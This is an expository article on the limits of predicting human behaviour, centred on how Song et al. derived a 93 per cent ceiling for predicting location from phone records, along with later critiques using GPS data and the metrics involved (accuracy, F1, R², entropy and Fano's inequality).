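# Limits to the predictability of human behaviour, for individuals and populations, offline and online

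## What it means to say that behaviour is predictable

The predictability of human behaviour is how accurately someone who knows the past can say what a person or population will do next. Sociologists, physicists and computer scientists study it, and courts, hospitals, schools and transport planners already act on such forecasts. Much of the research concerns the errors in these forecasts. Some errors come from limited data or poor models and would be removed by more work, but others may come from chance and be impossible to remove.

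There is no single answer to how predictable behaviour is, as Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) note in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*. Song et al. (2010) calculated from mobile phone records that an ideal algorithm could correctly predict a typical person's whereabouts in the next hour 93 per cent of the time. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict…*, tried to forecast hundreds of facts about teenagers and their families, and reached a median R² of 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. People may be more predictable from hour to hour than over years, but comparing these two figures cannot establish that, because the first is the share of correct predictions an ideal algorithm could make about location, while the second measures how much better actual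 models did than guessing the average.

### What a claim of predictability must specify

The claim that "location is 93 per cent predictable" is incomplete unless it specifies what exactly is being predicted, whether for individuals or populations, how far ahead, at what resolution, from what information and against what baseline. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, found that both enthusiasts and sceptics argued without specifying these things. A good forecast of a film's takings a few days ahead doesn't show that anyone can pick a blockbuster months ahead, and some forecasting can be useful even though forecasters have failed to foresee financial crises.

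The target is the thing to predict, and small changes in its wording can affect how predictable it is. Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that it is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when. They also point out that prediction is harder over a longer horizon, the time between making a prediction and the event. For example, a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

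Behaviour can be easier to predict for a population than for an individual. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a 10 per cent chance of moving house next year, independently of the others. A forecaster who knows nothing else can predict that about 1,000 will move, and will usually be within 60 of the true total, but can give only a 10 per cent probability for any one person. Some definitions of predictability cover both levels. Wright and Goodwin's definition, which appears in *As good as it gets?* (2024), requires well-calibrated probabilities and a range of possible outcomes that is not too broad. A forecast of 10 per cent for everyone is well calibrated, since about one in ten of these people does move, but it does not help identify who will move. The margin of 60 also depends on people moving independently. When they copy one another or respond to the same event, individual errors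 no longer cancel in the total.

Resolution is how specific a prediction has to be. Song et al. used phone records to locate people by the nearest tower. Each tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average, so a person who walked to the corner shop often stayed in the same "place". Broad outcomes are also easier to predict in surveys. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for composite scales, which combine several survey answers, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. They had expected this because the quirks of single answers partly cancel out when combined.

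Predictability also depends on what information the predictor may use. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) applied the same kind of calculation as Song et al. to Gowalla, a service on which people logged the places they visited, and found that the highest possible accuracy clustered around 40 per cent. People chose which visits to log, so the data leave out most of the long hours at home that make an hourly record so regular.

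Predictions differ in when they are made as well as in what they predict. An advance prediction uses only what was known before the process began, while an early-observation prediction is made after the forecaster has watched the first part of it. Martin and colleagues give the example of a film's total takings, which are much easier to estimate after the opening weekend. That estimate can help a distributor adjust the marketing, but it doesn't help anyone make a successful film. Martin and colleagues prefer advance prediction because they want to know what makes things succeed. Early observation is legitimate for someone who only wants to know which films will keep selling.

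Set out in this way, the two headline results have little in common beyond the individual level.

| | Song et al. | Cantrell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | nearest phone tower | 484 outcomes, from school grades to household income |
| Level | individual | individual child or family |
| Horizon | one hour | about six years |
| Resolution | about 3 square kilometres | a survey answer, measurement or composite scale |
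| Information | three months of the person's own locations | surveys from birth to age nine |
| Baseline | most-visited place at that hour of the week | a model using one earlier survey item |
| Measure | share of correct guesses | R² |
| Status of the figure | calculated upper limit | score of models actually built |

### Accuracy, base rates and skill

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is the most natural measure, but it is often misleading because it depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. If 100 people in 1,000 will lose their jobs next year, a rule that always predicts "no" is 90 per cent accurate but finds none of them. A model that flags 100 people and is right about 50 of them is more informative, but it raises 50 false alarms and misses 50 real cases, so its accuracy is also 90 per cent.

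The F1 score distinguishes the model that names 100 people from the rule that always answers "no". It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of predicted events that happened and the share of actual events that were predicted. Both shares are one half for the model, so its F1 score is 0.5, while the rule scores 0. An F1 score is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the event is, because always answering "yes" scores 0.18 when one case in ten is positive and 0.67 when half are.

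Accuracy can be a misleading measure of predictability when an event is rare, as meteorologists recognised in the 1880s. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes tornado forecasts by Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, 96.6 per cent of which were correct. G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been correct 98.2 per cent of the time. Finley's forecasts still had some value, because they predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms (an F1 of 0.37). Gilbert calculated that the same number of tornado forecasts issued at random would have predicted about two, and he proposed a score that gives credit only for hits beyond that number.

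Gilbert's "no tornado" rule is a baseline, a simple rule against which to compare a complex one. For location, the obvious baseline is to guess the person's usual place. If someone spends 14 hours a day at home, always guessing "home" is 58 per cent accurate, so a tracking system that reaches 60 per cent adds almost nothing. Song et al. guessed each person's most visited place for each hour of the week and were right about 70 per cent of the time. Such rules work because people mostly stay put, but guessing "home" can never predict where someone will go when they leave the house.

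For quantities such as income or grades, researchers commonly use R². Suppose four pupils have grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Guessing the average, 3, for every pupil gives squared errors that total 2. A model that predicts 2.5, 3, 3 and 3.5 has squared errors that total 0.5, a quarter as much, so its R² is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A model that does worse than guessing the average has a negative R². R² has no units, so researchers can compare it across outcomes as different as body weight and household income. Martin and colleagues prefer it to F1 partly because F1 requires a cut-off between success and failure, and a researcher can move the cut-off until the task becomes easy.

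A model with a low R² can still be useful for comparing groups. Suppose again that one person in ten will lose a job, and that a model correctly sorts people into two equal groups, one with a 5 per cent risk and the other with 15 per cent. An insurer or a public health agency would want to know that one group runs three times the risk of the other. Yet the R² is only 0.03, because R² measures how well the model predicts what will happen to a given person, and the model is nearly useless for that.

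Two sound tests of the same model can lead to very different conclusions about how predictable behaviour is. Hofman and colleagues used a single model to predict how widely each post in a month of Twitter data would spread, and changed only the details of the test. When they used part of the data and scored the model by how reliably it ranked successes above failures, its predictions could be described as "extremely accurate". Scored by R² on all the data, the model left 60 per cent of the variation unexplained.

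Skill is how much better a model predicts than a baseline. The term comes from weather forecasting, where the usual baselines predict that tomorrow will be like today or like the historical average for the date. Cantrell and colleagues calculate skill by subtracting the baseline's R² from the model's, and one of their examples shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Their best procedure predicted the height of 15-year-olds with an R² of 0.62. A baseline model that used only the child's sex reached 0.33, so the skill looked high, at 0.29. When they added the child's height at nine, relative to others of that age, to the baseline model, its R² also rose to 0.62, which reduced the skill to zero.

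### Entropy

The 93 per cent figure comes from entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the behaviour itself, in bits, rather than the success of any model. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, four equally likely possibilities have two, and eight have three. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because most tosses turn out as expected, and a two-headed coin has none. Lower entropy goes with a higher attainable accuracy. The best possible guesser is right half the time with the fair coin, nine times in ten with the biased one and always with the two-headed one.

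The predictability of a sequence depends on the order of its items as well as their frequency. If a coin always alternates between heads and tails, someone who only counts the results has one bit of uncertainty about the next toss, while someone who remembers the last toss has none. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next item in a sequence once the earlier items are known, and for this coin it is zero. Daily life also has some regular order. A person who was at home at seven on a Tuesday, for example, is quite likely to be at work by nine.

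Entropy determines the best attainable accuracy exactly when there are only two options. For more than two, Fano's inequality uses the entropy and the number of options to set an upper limit on how often any guesser can be right. Researchers can therefore calculate a limit on predictive accuracy without building a predictive model.

### Three kinds of limit

Inaccurate predictions may reflect any of three limits. Achieved performance is how well existing models predict. The predictability ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach on the same task with the same information. The full-information limit is what would remain unpredictable even to someone who knew everything that could be known before the event.

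Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show how achieved performance differs from the ceiling. A model must give the same prediction for all children whose recorded answers at age nine are identical, and the best choice is the true average of their outcomes. If half of them end up with a grade of 2 and half with a 3, the best prediction is 2.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. This is the irreducible error, which remains even when the best possible model uses all the stated information. A model that has learned from too few children and predicts 2.8 has an average squared error of 0.34. Lundberg and colleagues call the extra 0.09 learning error.

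Data on more children or a better algorithm can remove the 0.09 but not the 0.25. A new survey question might remove the 0.25, if the answers separated the children who will end up with a 2 from those who will end up with a 3. But each added question leaves fewer children with the same answers, which makes the averages harder to learn.

The term "irreducible error" can mislead. Yan and Rahal argue that such error is irreducible only for a given set of information. They reserve "aleatoric" for randomness that would remain even with perfect knowledge, and attribute all other error to a lack of knowledge: a badly measured outcome, missing or badly measured features, or a model that has not found the true relationship. Martin and colleagues contrast the roll of a die with the return of a comet. If social outcomes are more like the die, even a perfect predictor could only give their probabilities.

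By these definitions, the 93 per cent is a predictability ceiling for one kind of record. No algorithm had to reach it, and a colleague with access to the person's diary might well exceed it. The 0.03 is achieved performance. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is useful to compare achieved performance with the ceiling on the same task. Better algorithms are worth developing when the gap is wide but not when it is narrow, even if accuracy is poor.

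Attributing poor predictions to chance takes two further steps. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions for each. Inferring a low ceiling from low scores requires models varied enough, and data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. Inferring chance from a low ceiling also requires ruling out that the data lacked something relevant or that the outcome was badly defined. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply these conditions to the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict the lives of 15-year-olds from the survey that Cantrell and colleagues later used. The 160 submissions were varied enough, but there were only 4,242 families for 12,942 features, and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had missed. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that predictions from the data usually available are likely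 to be poor, but not that the contest proved life outcomes inherently unpredictable.

Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know whether all the removable error has been removed, because the random part cannot be measured on its own. That seems right for a single life, which happens only once, but less convincing for a process that can be run many times from the same starting point. If those runs end differently, nothing knowable at the start could have predicted which outcome each would have. The starting points can be identical in every respect in a computer simulation, but in an experiment with people they are identical only in what the experimenter controls.

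## How a ceiling on predicting movement is computed from phone records

Song, Qu, Blumm and Barabási (2010), in *Limits of predictability in human mobility*, calculated their figure of 93 per cent from how repetitive people's phone records were, without forecasting anybody's movements. They turned each person's calls into an hourly sequence of places and estimated its entropy rate to measure how repetitive it was. They then used Fano's inequality to convert the entropy into a maximum accuracy, which is how often the best possible guesser could be right. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, list uses of the method on share prices, health records and cyberattacks, and other researchers have tried it on taxi demand and web browsing.

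### From phone calls to a sequence of places

For billing, a phone company records the nearest tower each time a customer uses the phone. Song et al. used three months of these records for 50,000 people chosen from about 10 million anonymous customers. Each "place" is the area around one tower. Of the two people they use as examples, one appeared at 22 towers within a region of 30 kilometres, and the other at 76 towers spread over about 90 kilometres.

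The study included only people who had visited more than two places and had used the phone at least once every two hours on average. This excludes people who hardly leave home or seldom make calls, so the results describe fairly heavy phone users rather than the whole population.

Even these records have large gaps. Twelve evenly spaced calls a day would reveal someone's location in half of all hours, but people make calls in bursts with long gaps between them, and a typical user had no recorded location in about 70 per cent of hours. The entropy calculation needs a location for every hour, so Song et al. examined how the entropy of a record depended on the share of missing hours, and extrapolated to a record with none missing. They tested this method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour, and found that it worked well when fewer than 80 per cent of the hours were missing.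 They then dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps, which left 45,000.

For a typical person in the study, then, the person's location was unknown for most of the hours behind the 93 per cent figure. The check on 100 people is reassuring, but that is a small group to support an extrapolation made for 45,000.

### Three measures of entropy

Song et al. calculated three entropies for each person, each using more of the record than the one before. To illustrate, suppose someone goes from home (A) to a shop (B), back home (A), to the office (C), to a café (D) and back to the office (C), and then does the same again. The record is ABACDCABACDC, which Alessandretti and Szell (2022) use in *Urban Mobility* as an example of a regular routine.

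The random entropy equals log₂ N, where N is the number of different places. With four places it is 2 bits. This would be the uncertainty about a person's next place if they were equally likely to go to any of the four.

The frequency-based entropy also accounts for how often the person visits each place. If p is a place's share of all visits, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where Σ means adding up over all places. In the example, A and C each have a third of the visits and B and D each have a sixth, which gives 1.92 bits. This is only slightly below the random entropy of 2 bits because the shares are similar. The gap can be much wider when the shares are more unequal. In an example from Alessandretti and Szell, a person visits one place 270 times and another 30 times, which gives a random entropy of 1 bit and a frequency-based entropy of 0.47 bits.

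The order-sensitive entropy, which Song et al. call the actual entropy, also depends on the sequence. They write it as −Σ P(T′) log₂ P(T′), where T′ is an ordered stretch of places in the record and P(T′) is the probability of finding it, but the rest of the calculation uses the entropy rate. In the example, the shop always leads back home and the café always leads back to the office, so someone who remembers the sequence is less uncertain than someone who only knows the shares. When each item is an hour, as in the phone study, the order also reflects how long people stay, because a night at home appears as a run of identical letters.

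The order-sensitive entropy is never higher than the frequency-based entropy, which is never higher than the random entropy, because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average. Shuffling a long record at random would remove any information in its order, so the order-sensitive and frequency-based entropies would be the same.

### Estimating the entropy rate by hand

The first two entropies can be calculated by counting. The third is much harder to calculate directly because it requires the probability of every possible stretch of movement, and three months contain only about 2,200 hours, too few to estimate those probabilities. Song et al. instead used an estimator from Lempel-Ziv compression, which shrinks computer files by replacing a repeated stretch with a reference to its earlier appearance. The more regular a record is, the longer its repeated stretches are.

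If a person's entropy rate is S bits per item, there are roughly 2^(SL) different stretches of length L that they are likely to produce. In a record of n items, a stretch has probably appeared before if that number is smaller than n, and probably has not if it is larger. Repeats therefore tend to reach a length of about log₂ n divided by S. A researcher can measure the typical length of the repeats and estimate S as about log₂ n divided by that length.

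In practice, the researcher goes through the record one position at a time. At each position, the task is to find the longest stretch starting there that already appears in full somewhere earlier in the record, and to add one to its length. The result, written Λ, is the length of the shortest stretch that is new. For the 12 visits in the example, the results are:

| Position | Place | Longest stretch seen before | Λ |
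|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 1 |
| 2 | B | none | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 2 |
| 4 | C | none | 1 |
| 5 | D | none | 1 |
| 6 | C | C | 2 |
| 7 | A | ABACDC | 7 |
| 8 | B | BACDC | 6 |
| 9 | A | ACDC | 5 |
| 10 | C | CDC | 4 |
| 11 | D | DC | 3 |
| 12 | C | C | 2 |

The values of Λ jump at position 7, where the routine starts again. They add up to 35, an average of 2.92. Since log₂ 12 is 3.58, the estimated entropy rate is 3.58 / 2.92 = 1.23 bits, well below the frequency-based estimate of 1.92 bits. The logarithm must be base 2 because the next step works in bits. Xu, Yin and colleagues found that several researchers had used natural logarithms here, which made behaviour look more predictable than it was.

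The same visits in a jumbled order, such as ACDABCCADACB, contain hardly any repeated sequences. The values of Λ then add up to only 22, and the estimate is 1.96 bits.

Both estimates are too high because twelve visits are too few. The estimate for the jumbled record is slightly above its frequency-based entropy, which the true value cannot exceed. The estimate for the first example is 1.23, but the entropy rate would be zero if the person repeated the routine for ever. With ten rounds of the routine instead of two, the estimate falls to 0.40, and it continues to fall as the record grows. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) describes this convergence as very slow, especially for people who visit many places, and notes that overestimating the entropy makes the calculated ceiling too low.

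### From entropy to a maximum accuracy

*A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (Smith, Wieser and colleagues, 2014) explains how the ceiling follows from Fano's inequality. Most of the derivation comes from the supporting material to the original study.

At any moment in a person's record, each of the N places has some probability of coming next, given everything before it. A guesser who knows all of that history can do no better than name the most likely place, and will be right with that place's probability, π. Varying the guesses doesn't help. If the person will be at home next with probability 0.7 and at work with probability 0.3, always guessing home is right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing home in 70 per cent of cases and work in 30 per cent is right only 58 per cent of the time.

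The next step is to find the greatest uncertainty that is compatible with a given π. The uncertainty about the next place has two parts. One is whether the best guess is right, which is a question with two possible answers and has an entropy of H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂ (1 − π). The other part arises only when the best guess is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − π, and concerns which of the other N − 1 places the person has gone to. That uncertainty is greatest when all the others are equally likely, and then amounts to log₂ (N − 1). The total is therefore at most

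H(π) + (1 − π) log₂ (N − 1).

Four places with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 have an entropy of 1.16 bits. If the three less likely places had probabilities of 0.1 each, the best guess would be right just as often, but the entropy would be 1.36 bits, which is the value the formula gives.

So far this concerns a single moment, and π changes from one moment to another. It will be close to 1 at three in the morning and lower at lunchtime. Let P be the average of π over all moments, which is how often the best possible guesser is right in the long run. A graph of the formula against π is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like an arch. For any such curve, the average of the heights at several points is no greater than the height at the average point (a result known as Jensen's inequality). The average uncertainty, which is the entropy rate S, therefore cannot exceed the value of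 the formula at P:

S ≤ H(P) + (1 − P) log₂ (N − 1).

The right-hand side shrinks as P grows from 1/N, the accuracy of pure guesswork, to 1. If P were too high, the right-hand side would be smaller than the entropy in the person's record, which is impossible. The highest value of P that is still possible is the one that makes the two sides equal:

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log₂ (N − 1).

The equation can't be rearranged to give P directly, so a computer tries values until one fits. Suppose a person has an entropy rate of 0.8 bits, which was typical in the study, and visits 76 places, like the second example user. The logarithm in the equation is then log₂ 75, or 6.23. If P is 0.90, the right-hand side is 0.469 + 0.623 = 1.09, which is too large. If P is 0.95, it is 0.286 + 0.311 = 0.60, which is too small. At 0.93 it is 0.366 + 0.436 = 0.80, so the ceiling is about 93 per cent.

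For the same entropy, the ceiling is lower when N is smaller. It falls to about 91 per cent with 22 places instead of 76. When there are more places the person might be, a wrong guess can leave more uncertainty, so fewer wrong guesses account for the same entropy. Song et al. counted every place in a person's record as a possible next place. Smith and colleagues later obtained lower ceilings by counting only the places the person could reach in one step.

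The derivation also makes the ceiling higher than it need be, because it treats all places except the most likely one as equally likely and averages entropy over moments that differ in predictability. The averaging can matter a good deal even when there are only two places. If a person's next place is certain half the time and a fair coin toss between the two the other half, the best possible guesser is right 75 per cent of the time. The entropy rate is 0.5 bits, halfway between 0 and 1, and the equation gives a ceiling of 89 per cent. Entropy determines the best accuracy exactly for a single coin toss, but not when it is averaged over tosses of different coins. The true ceiling may therefore be lower than the one Song et al. calculated.

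### What Song et al. found

The random entropy peaked at about 6 bits, the uncertainty of choosing among 2⁶ = 64 equally likely places. The order-sensitive entropy peaked at 0.8 bits. Someone who knows the sequence of places a person has visited is therefore, on average, about as uncertain of where that person will be in the next hour as if there were only 2^0.8 = 1.74 equally likely places, even though many people visited dozens.

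The ceiling from the random entropy was close to zero. The ceiling from the frequency-based entropy varied widely from person to person and was most often about 30 per cent, while the ceiling from the order-sensitive entropy clustered tightly around 93 per cent. Song et al. correctly conclude that a significant share of predictability lies in the order of people's visits. But in an hourly record, that order includes the fact that a person who was at home an hour ago is probably still there, so the difference between 30 and 93 per cent is not evidence that people follow elaborate routines.

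The baseline method was to guess a person's usual place for that hour of the week, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. If someone was at one tower on ten Mondays between 8 and 9 a.m., at a second on two and at a third on one, the first tower is the usual place, and guessing it would be right on 10 of the 13 Mondays. Accuracy was about 90 per cent at night and lowest between noon and 1 p.m. and between 6 and 7 p.m., when many people are on the way to lunch or home. If a person moved at random among 64 places, a guess would be right less than 2 per cent of the time.

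Song et al. treat the 70 per cent as a lower limit on predictability, because the rule ignores where the person was an hour earlier. The best achievable accuracy should then lie between 70 and 93 per cent. But the lower figure is a little too high, because Song et al. chose the usual place from the same records they used to score it, and those records are sparse. Three months contain only 13 Mondays, and a typical user's location at any given hour is known on perhaps four of them. Somebody who had to name the usual place in advance would probably do slightly worse.

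People spent about 60 per cent of their time in their two most visited places, typically home and work. An algorithm that predicted only these two places would therefore be right at most about 60 per cent of the time. Covering all of a person's time takes several dozen places, most of which account for very little of it. Alessandretti and Szell review other research that points to similar regularity. About half of people's daily movements consist of either staying in one place or going back and forth between two, and people are especially likely to return to a place 24, 48 or 72 hours after being there.

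Song et al. were less surprised by the 93 per cent ceiling than by how little it varied between people. Most people in the study stayed within 1 to 10 kilometres of the centre of their movements, but a few regularly covered hundreds. Beyond about 10 kilometres the ceiling hardly changed with distance, and people who ranged over 100 kilometres were as predictable as those who ranged over 10. Song et al. had expected the travellers to be much harder to predict. But long journeys can be routine, as a commute is, and an observer who records only which tower a phone uses cannot distinguish a move to the next tower from one across the country. No user had a ceiling below 80 per cent, and the ceiling did not differ significantly by age, sex, language group or population density, or between town and country.

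Some of this uniformity comes from measuring accuracy rather than error, because people with similar accuracy ceilings can have considerably different minimum error rates. For a person with 76 places, an increase in entropy from 0.5 to 1.5 bits lowers the ceiling only from 96 to 86 per cent, but it more than triples the share of hours that even the best guesser would get wrong, from 4 to 14 per cent.

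Song et al. also found that people were about as regular at weekends as on weekdays, and suggested that regularity may be intrinsic to human activity rather than imposed by work schedules. Work schedules alone can't explain the regularity, since most people would then be far less regular on Sundays. But other outside influences might, because shops, churches, sports clubs and families have timetables too, and nearly everybody sleeps at night.

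### How to interpret the 93 per cent

The calculation measures how much regularity a record contains, but it doesn't show that any algorithm can exploit all of it. Journalists sometimes missed this distinction. In KDnuggets' *Study Makes It Official* (2010), a news story about the research, the reporter wrote that Barabási could guess where a reader would be "tomorrow at 3 p.m.", with 93 per cent accuracy on average. This treats an upper limit on accuracy as accuracy already achieved. The limit also applies to a guesser who knows where the person has been up to the hour before, not to one guessing a day ahead.

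Smith and colleagues point out that a high ceiling is less informative than a low one. If the ceiling were 20 per cent, nobody would need to look for an algorithm that was right half the time. A ceiling of 93 per cent leaves open whether the best algorithm would reach 92 per cent or 75. Only tests of real algorithms can settle that. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* (Lu, Wetter and colleagues, 2013) later reported such tests in Côte d'Ivoire, where simple models came close to a calculated ceiling of 88 per cent.

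The 93 per cent is also an average over all the hours of the week, and the remaining 7 per cent would mean about 12 hours of errors. The usual-place rule did best at night and worst when people were on the move, and any better algorithm would probably fail at similar times. The weekly average is therefore too optimistic a guide to how well anyone could predict where people go at lunchtime or after work.

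Entropy measures the uncertainty of an observer who has only the phone records, whatever its cause, so a high ceiling doesn't mean that a person's choices are determined. Someone who tosses a coin every evening to choose between two pubs near the same tower is choosing at random, but the records don't show which pub they chose. Conversely, a plumber who drives to a different address each morning may have fixed every visit a week earlier, and would still look unpredictable to that observer. Song et al. similarly note that behaviour can appear random to an outsider who doesn't know a person's motives and schedule.

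### Two assumptions: stable habits and no outside information

The derivation assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. If a person goes from the office to the gym on one evening in five in January, the same must be true in March. Without this assumption, there is no single entropy rate to estimate, and repeats early in the record are a poor guide to later movements.

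People's movements can look roughly stationary over a few weeks or months, but over longer periods people change jobs, move house and separate from partners. If someone starts a new job halfway through the three months, the new journeys have no match in the first half of the record, so the values of Λ drop and the estimated entropy rises, even if both routines are perfectly regular. If the record ends just before the change, it yields a high ceiling that will soon be irrelevant, because the calculation does not allow for the possibility that the routine will end. People also keep visiting new places, though less and less often, and a guesser who has only a list of someone's past locations cannot name a place that is not on it.

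One way to check the assumption is to see whether the entropy estimate settles as the record gets longer. *Collective Prediction of Individual Mobility Traces with Exponential Weights* (2015) reports this check for a random sample of movement records from a different dataset. In the overwhelming majority, the estimate was still changing when the record ended. The check does not show whether those people's movements were irregular or their records were too short to reveal the regularity. If a person's estimate has not settled, their ceiling should be treated with caution.

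The other assumption is that the guesser knows only the person's own past locations. The calculation leaves out the weather, the person's calendar and the whereabouts of friends. It also leaves out the time of day and the day of the week, except where a guesser could infer them from the preceding hours, for example if the person has just spent eight hours at home. Extra information can't lower an ideal guesser's accuracy, because the guesser can ignore it, and useful information could raise the accuracy above 93 per cent.

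## Tests of the movement ceiling: finer records, next places and longer horizons

Since Song et al. calculated their ceiling of 93 per cent, other researchers have recalculated it from GPS records, limited it to the moments when people move, and corrected the formula. Most of the new ceilings are lower. But the accuracy of some models has exceeded the calculated ceilings, so the method can also produce figures that are too low.

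### Staying put

Next-interval prediction means predicting where someone will be in the next fixed interval, such as the next hour, even if they have not moved. Next-place prediction means predicting where someone will go when they next move. For example, a person might be at home from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., at work until 5 p.m. and then at the gym for an hour. An hourly record of that day has 24 entries, and the guess "same place as the previous entry" is right for 21 of them. A record of the person's moves has three entries (work, gym, home), and the same guess is wrong for all of them.

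In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) measured both kinds of prediction on the same people. Their data came from the Copenhagen Networks Study, which gave smartphones to about 1,000 students, mostly at the Technical University of Denmark, and logged their positions for up to three years. The analysis covered the 604 participants whose location was known in at least half of all time slots.

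One study of students first imitated Song et al., using one-hour slots and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, each about the area a phone tower serves. The ceiling on predictability was 95.5 per cent, but guessing that each student would stay put was right in 88.3 per cent of hours. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from people not moving.

The result also depends on the length of the slot. With squares 400 metres wide, the stay-put rule was right 91 per cent of the time for 15-minute slots, but only about 70 per cent for four-hour slots, the longest. Ikanovic and Mollgaard conjecture that predictability approaches 100 per cent as the slots shrink or the squares grow. That seems right, since almost anyone could predict a person's location one second ahead, or a student's country one hour ahead.

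For next-place prediction, they removed the time students spent travelling and grouped the remaining GPS points into places, using a distance of five metres. They then recorded each stay as a single item, so that AABBBAC became ABAC. The ceiling fell to 71 per cent and changed by only a few percentage points when they raised the distance to 25 metres. Their baseline was a Markov model, which guesses the place that has most often followed the current one. It was right 40 per cent of the time.

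Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, found much the same in 454 participants. They used the same Copenhagen data, so their results check the method rather than provide evidence about other people. Across the students, a Markov model's accuracy at next-interval prediction correlated at 0.993 with the accuracy of the stay-put rule, which suggests that the model does so well because it mostly predicts that people will stay where they are.

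| | Task | Ceiling | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | next hour, squares of 1.7 km | 95.5% | 88.3% (stay put) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | next 15 minutes, squares of 50 m | about 95% | about 70% (stay put) |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | next place | 71.1% | 39.8% (Markov) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | next place | about 68% | about 40% (Markov) |

Some of Song et al.'s other findings still hold when the task changes. Ikanovic and Mollgaard found that students who travelled far were about as predictable as those who stayed nearby. The ceiling was more closely related to the number of places a student effectively chose among, but the correlation was only −0.26. Extroverts were very slightly harder to predict.

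Students may be harder to predict than other people. Cuttone and colleagues point out that they change classrooms several times a week and have no single workplace. Younger people may also explore more. An office worker's next place is probably easier to predict, but neither study can show how much easier.

### Places never visited before

A model that chooses among a person's past locations fails whenever the person goes somewhere new, and this happens often. Cuttone and colleagues found that between a fifth and a quarter of students' stops were at places not yet in their records. About 70 per cent of a student's places appeared only once. After a year, students were still adding about four places a week, and the average student had visited almost 200. The start of the record, when every place counts as new, even the student's home, therefore explains little of the result.

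New places alone therefore limit such a model to an accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent, however well it captures the person's routine. They also help to explain the low accuracy of real models. Cuttone and colleagues' best next-place model was right less than 45 per cent of the time. It could never predict a new place, so it was right for at most about 60 per cent of students' returns to known places.

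That model combined the student's current location with the time, the distance from home, recent calls and texts, and the phones nearby. Almost all of its accuracy came from the current location and the hour of the week, and calls and texts added very little. Cuttone and colleagues suggest that calendars, emails or class schedules might help more, because past locations don't reveal when plans change or people run late.

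Cuttone and colleagues also tried to predict when a person would go somewhere new, which would be useful even if nobody could predict where. People often went somewhere new after visiting certain locations, such as a central station, or after visiting another new place. The best model found 65 per cent of the visits to new places, but only 30 per cent of its predictions of a new place were correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.41. The study compared this with random guessing, which scores about 0.2. The model did little better than a tougher baseline, predicting a new place every time, which scores 0.33 if a fifth of stops are new and 0.40 if a quarter are.

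### Corrections to the ceiling

Smith and colleagues lowered the ceiling by counting only the places a person could reach in one step, since someone in the office can't get to a holiday cottage 300 kilometres away within the hour. To estimate how many places were reachable, they counted the different places that had directly followed each location in the person's record and took the largest count.

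The effect is small for regular people and large for irregular ones. For a person with an entropy rate of 0.8 bits, reducing the number of candidate places from 76 to 10 lowers the ceiling from 93 to 90 per cent. At 2 bits, the same change lowers it from 80 to 66 per cent. However, the corrected ceiling may be too low, because the count can miss places that the person could reach, such as a new café they have not yet gone to from home.

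Smith and colleagues applied the correction to 42 people from GeoLife, a collection of GPS tracks that Microsoft published. With squares about 100 metres wide, the ceiling fell by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the time step. It fell from 86 to 75 per cent for predictions five minutes ahead, and from 68 to 45 per cent for predictions an hour ahead.

Even before the correction, these ceilings are well below 93 per cent, because Smith and colleagues included only journeys and left out the long stays between them. Earlier researchers had included the stays in GeoLife and calculated a ceiling of about 92 per cent for the next hour, in areas of about a third of a square kilometre. Smith and colleagues obtained 74 to 78 per cent at a similar resolution with the same formula. Xu, Bi and colleagues report in their review of the field that predictability remains near 90 per cent even when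 the data distinguish individual buildings. Long stays explain this too, because a person who sleeps in one building for eight hours is easy to predict at any resolution.

Smith and colleagues' corrected ceiling was 97 per cent for predictions five minutes ahead with squares of 40 square kilometres, but 23 per cent for predictions an hour ahead with squares about 25 metres across. Only the square size and the time step changed. Just seven people had enough data for the lowest figure, so its exact value means little, but the ceiling clearly falls with smaller squares and longer time steps.

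Some estimates also need correcting because researchers used natural logarithms in the entropy estimator but base 2 in Fano's inequality. Song et al. had not stated the base. A number's natural logarithm is 0.69 times its base-2 logarithm, so the estimated entropy came out 31 per cent too low. For a person with 76 places, the error raises the ceiling from 93 to 95 per cent if the true entropy rate is 0.8 bits, and from 80 to 87 per cent if it is 2 bits.

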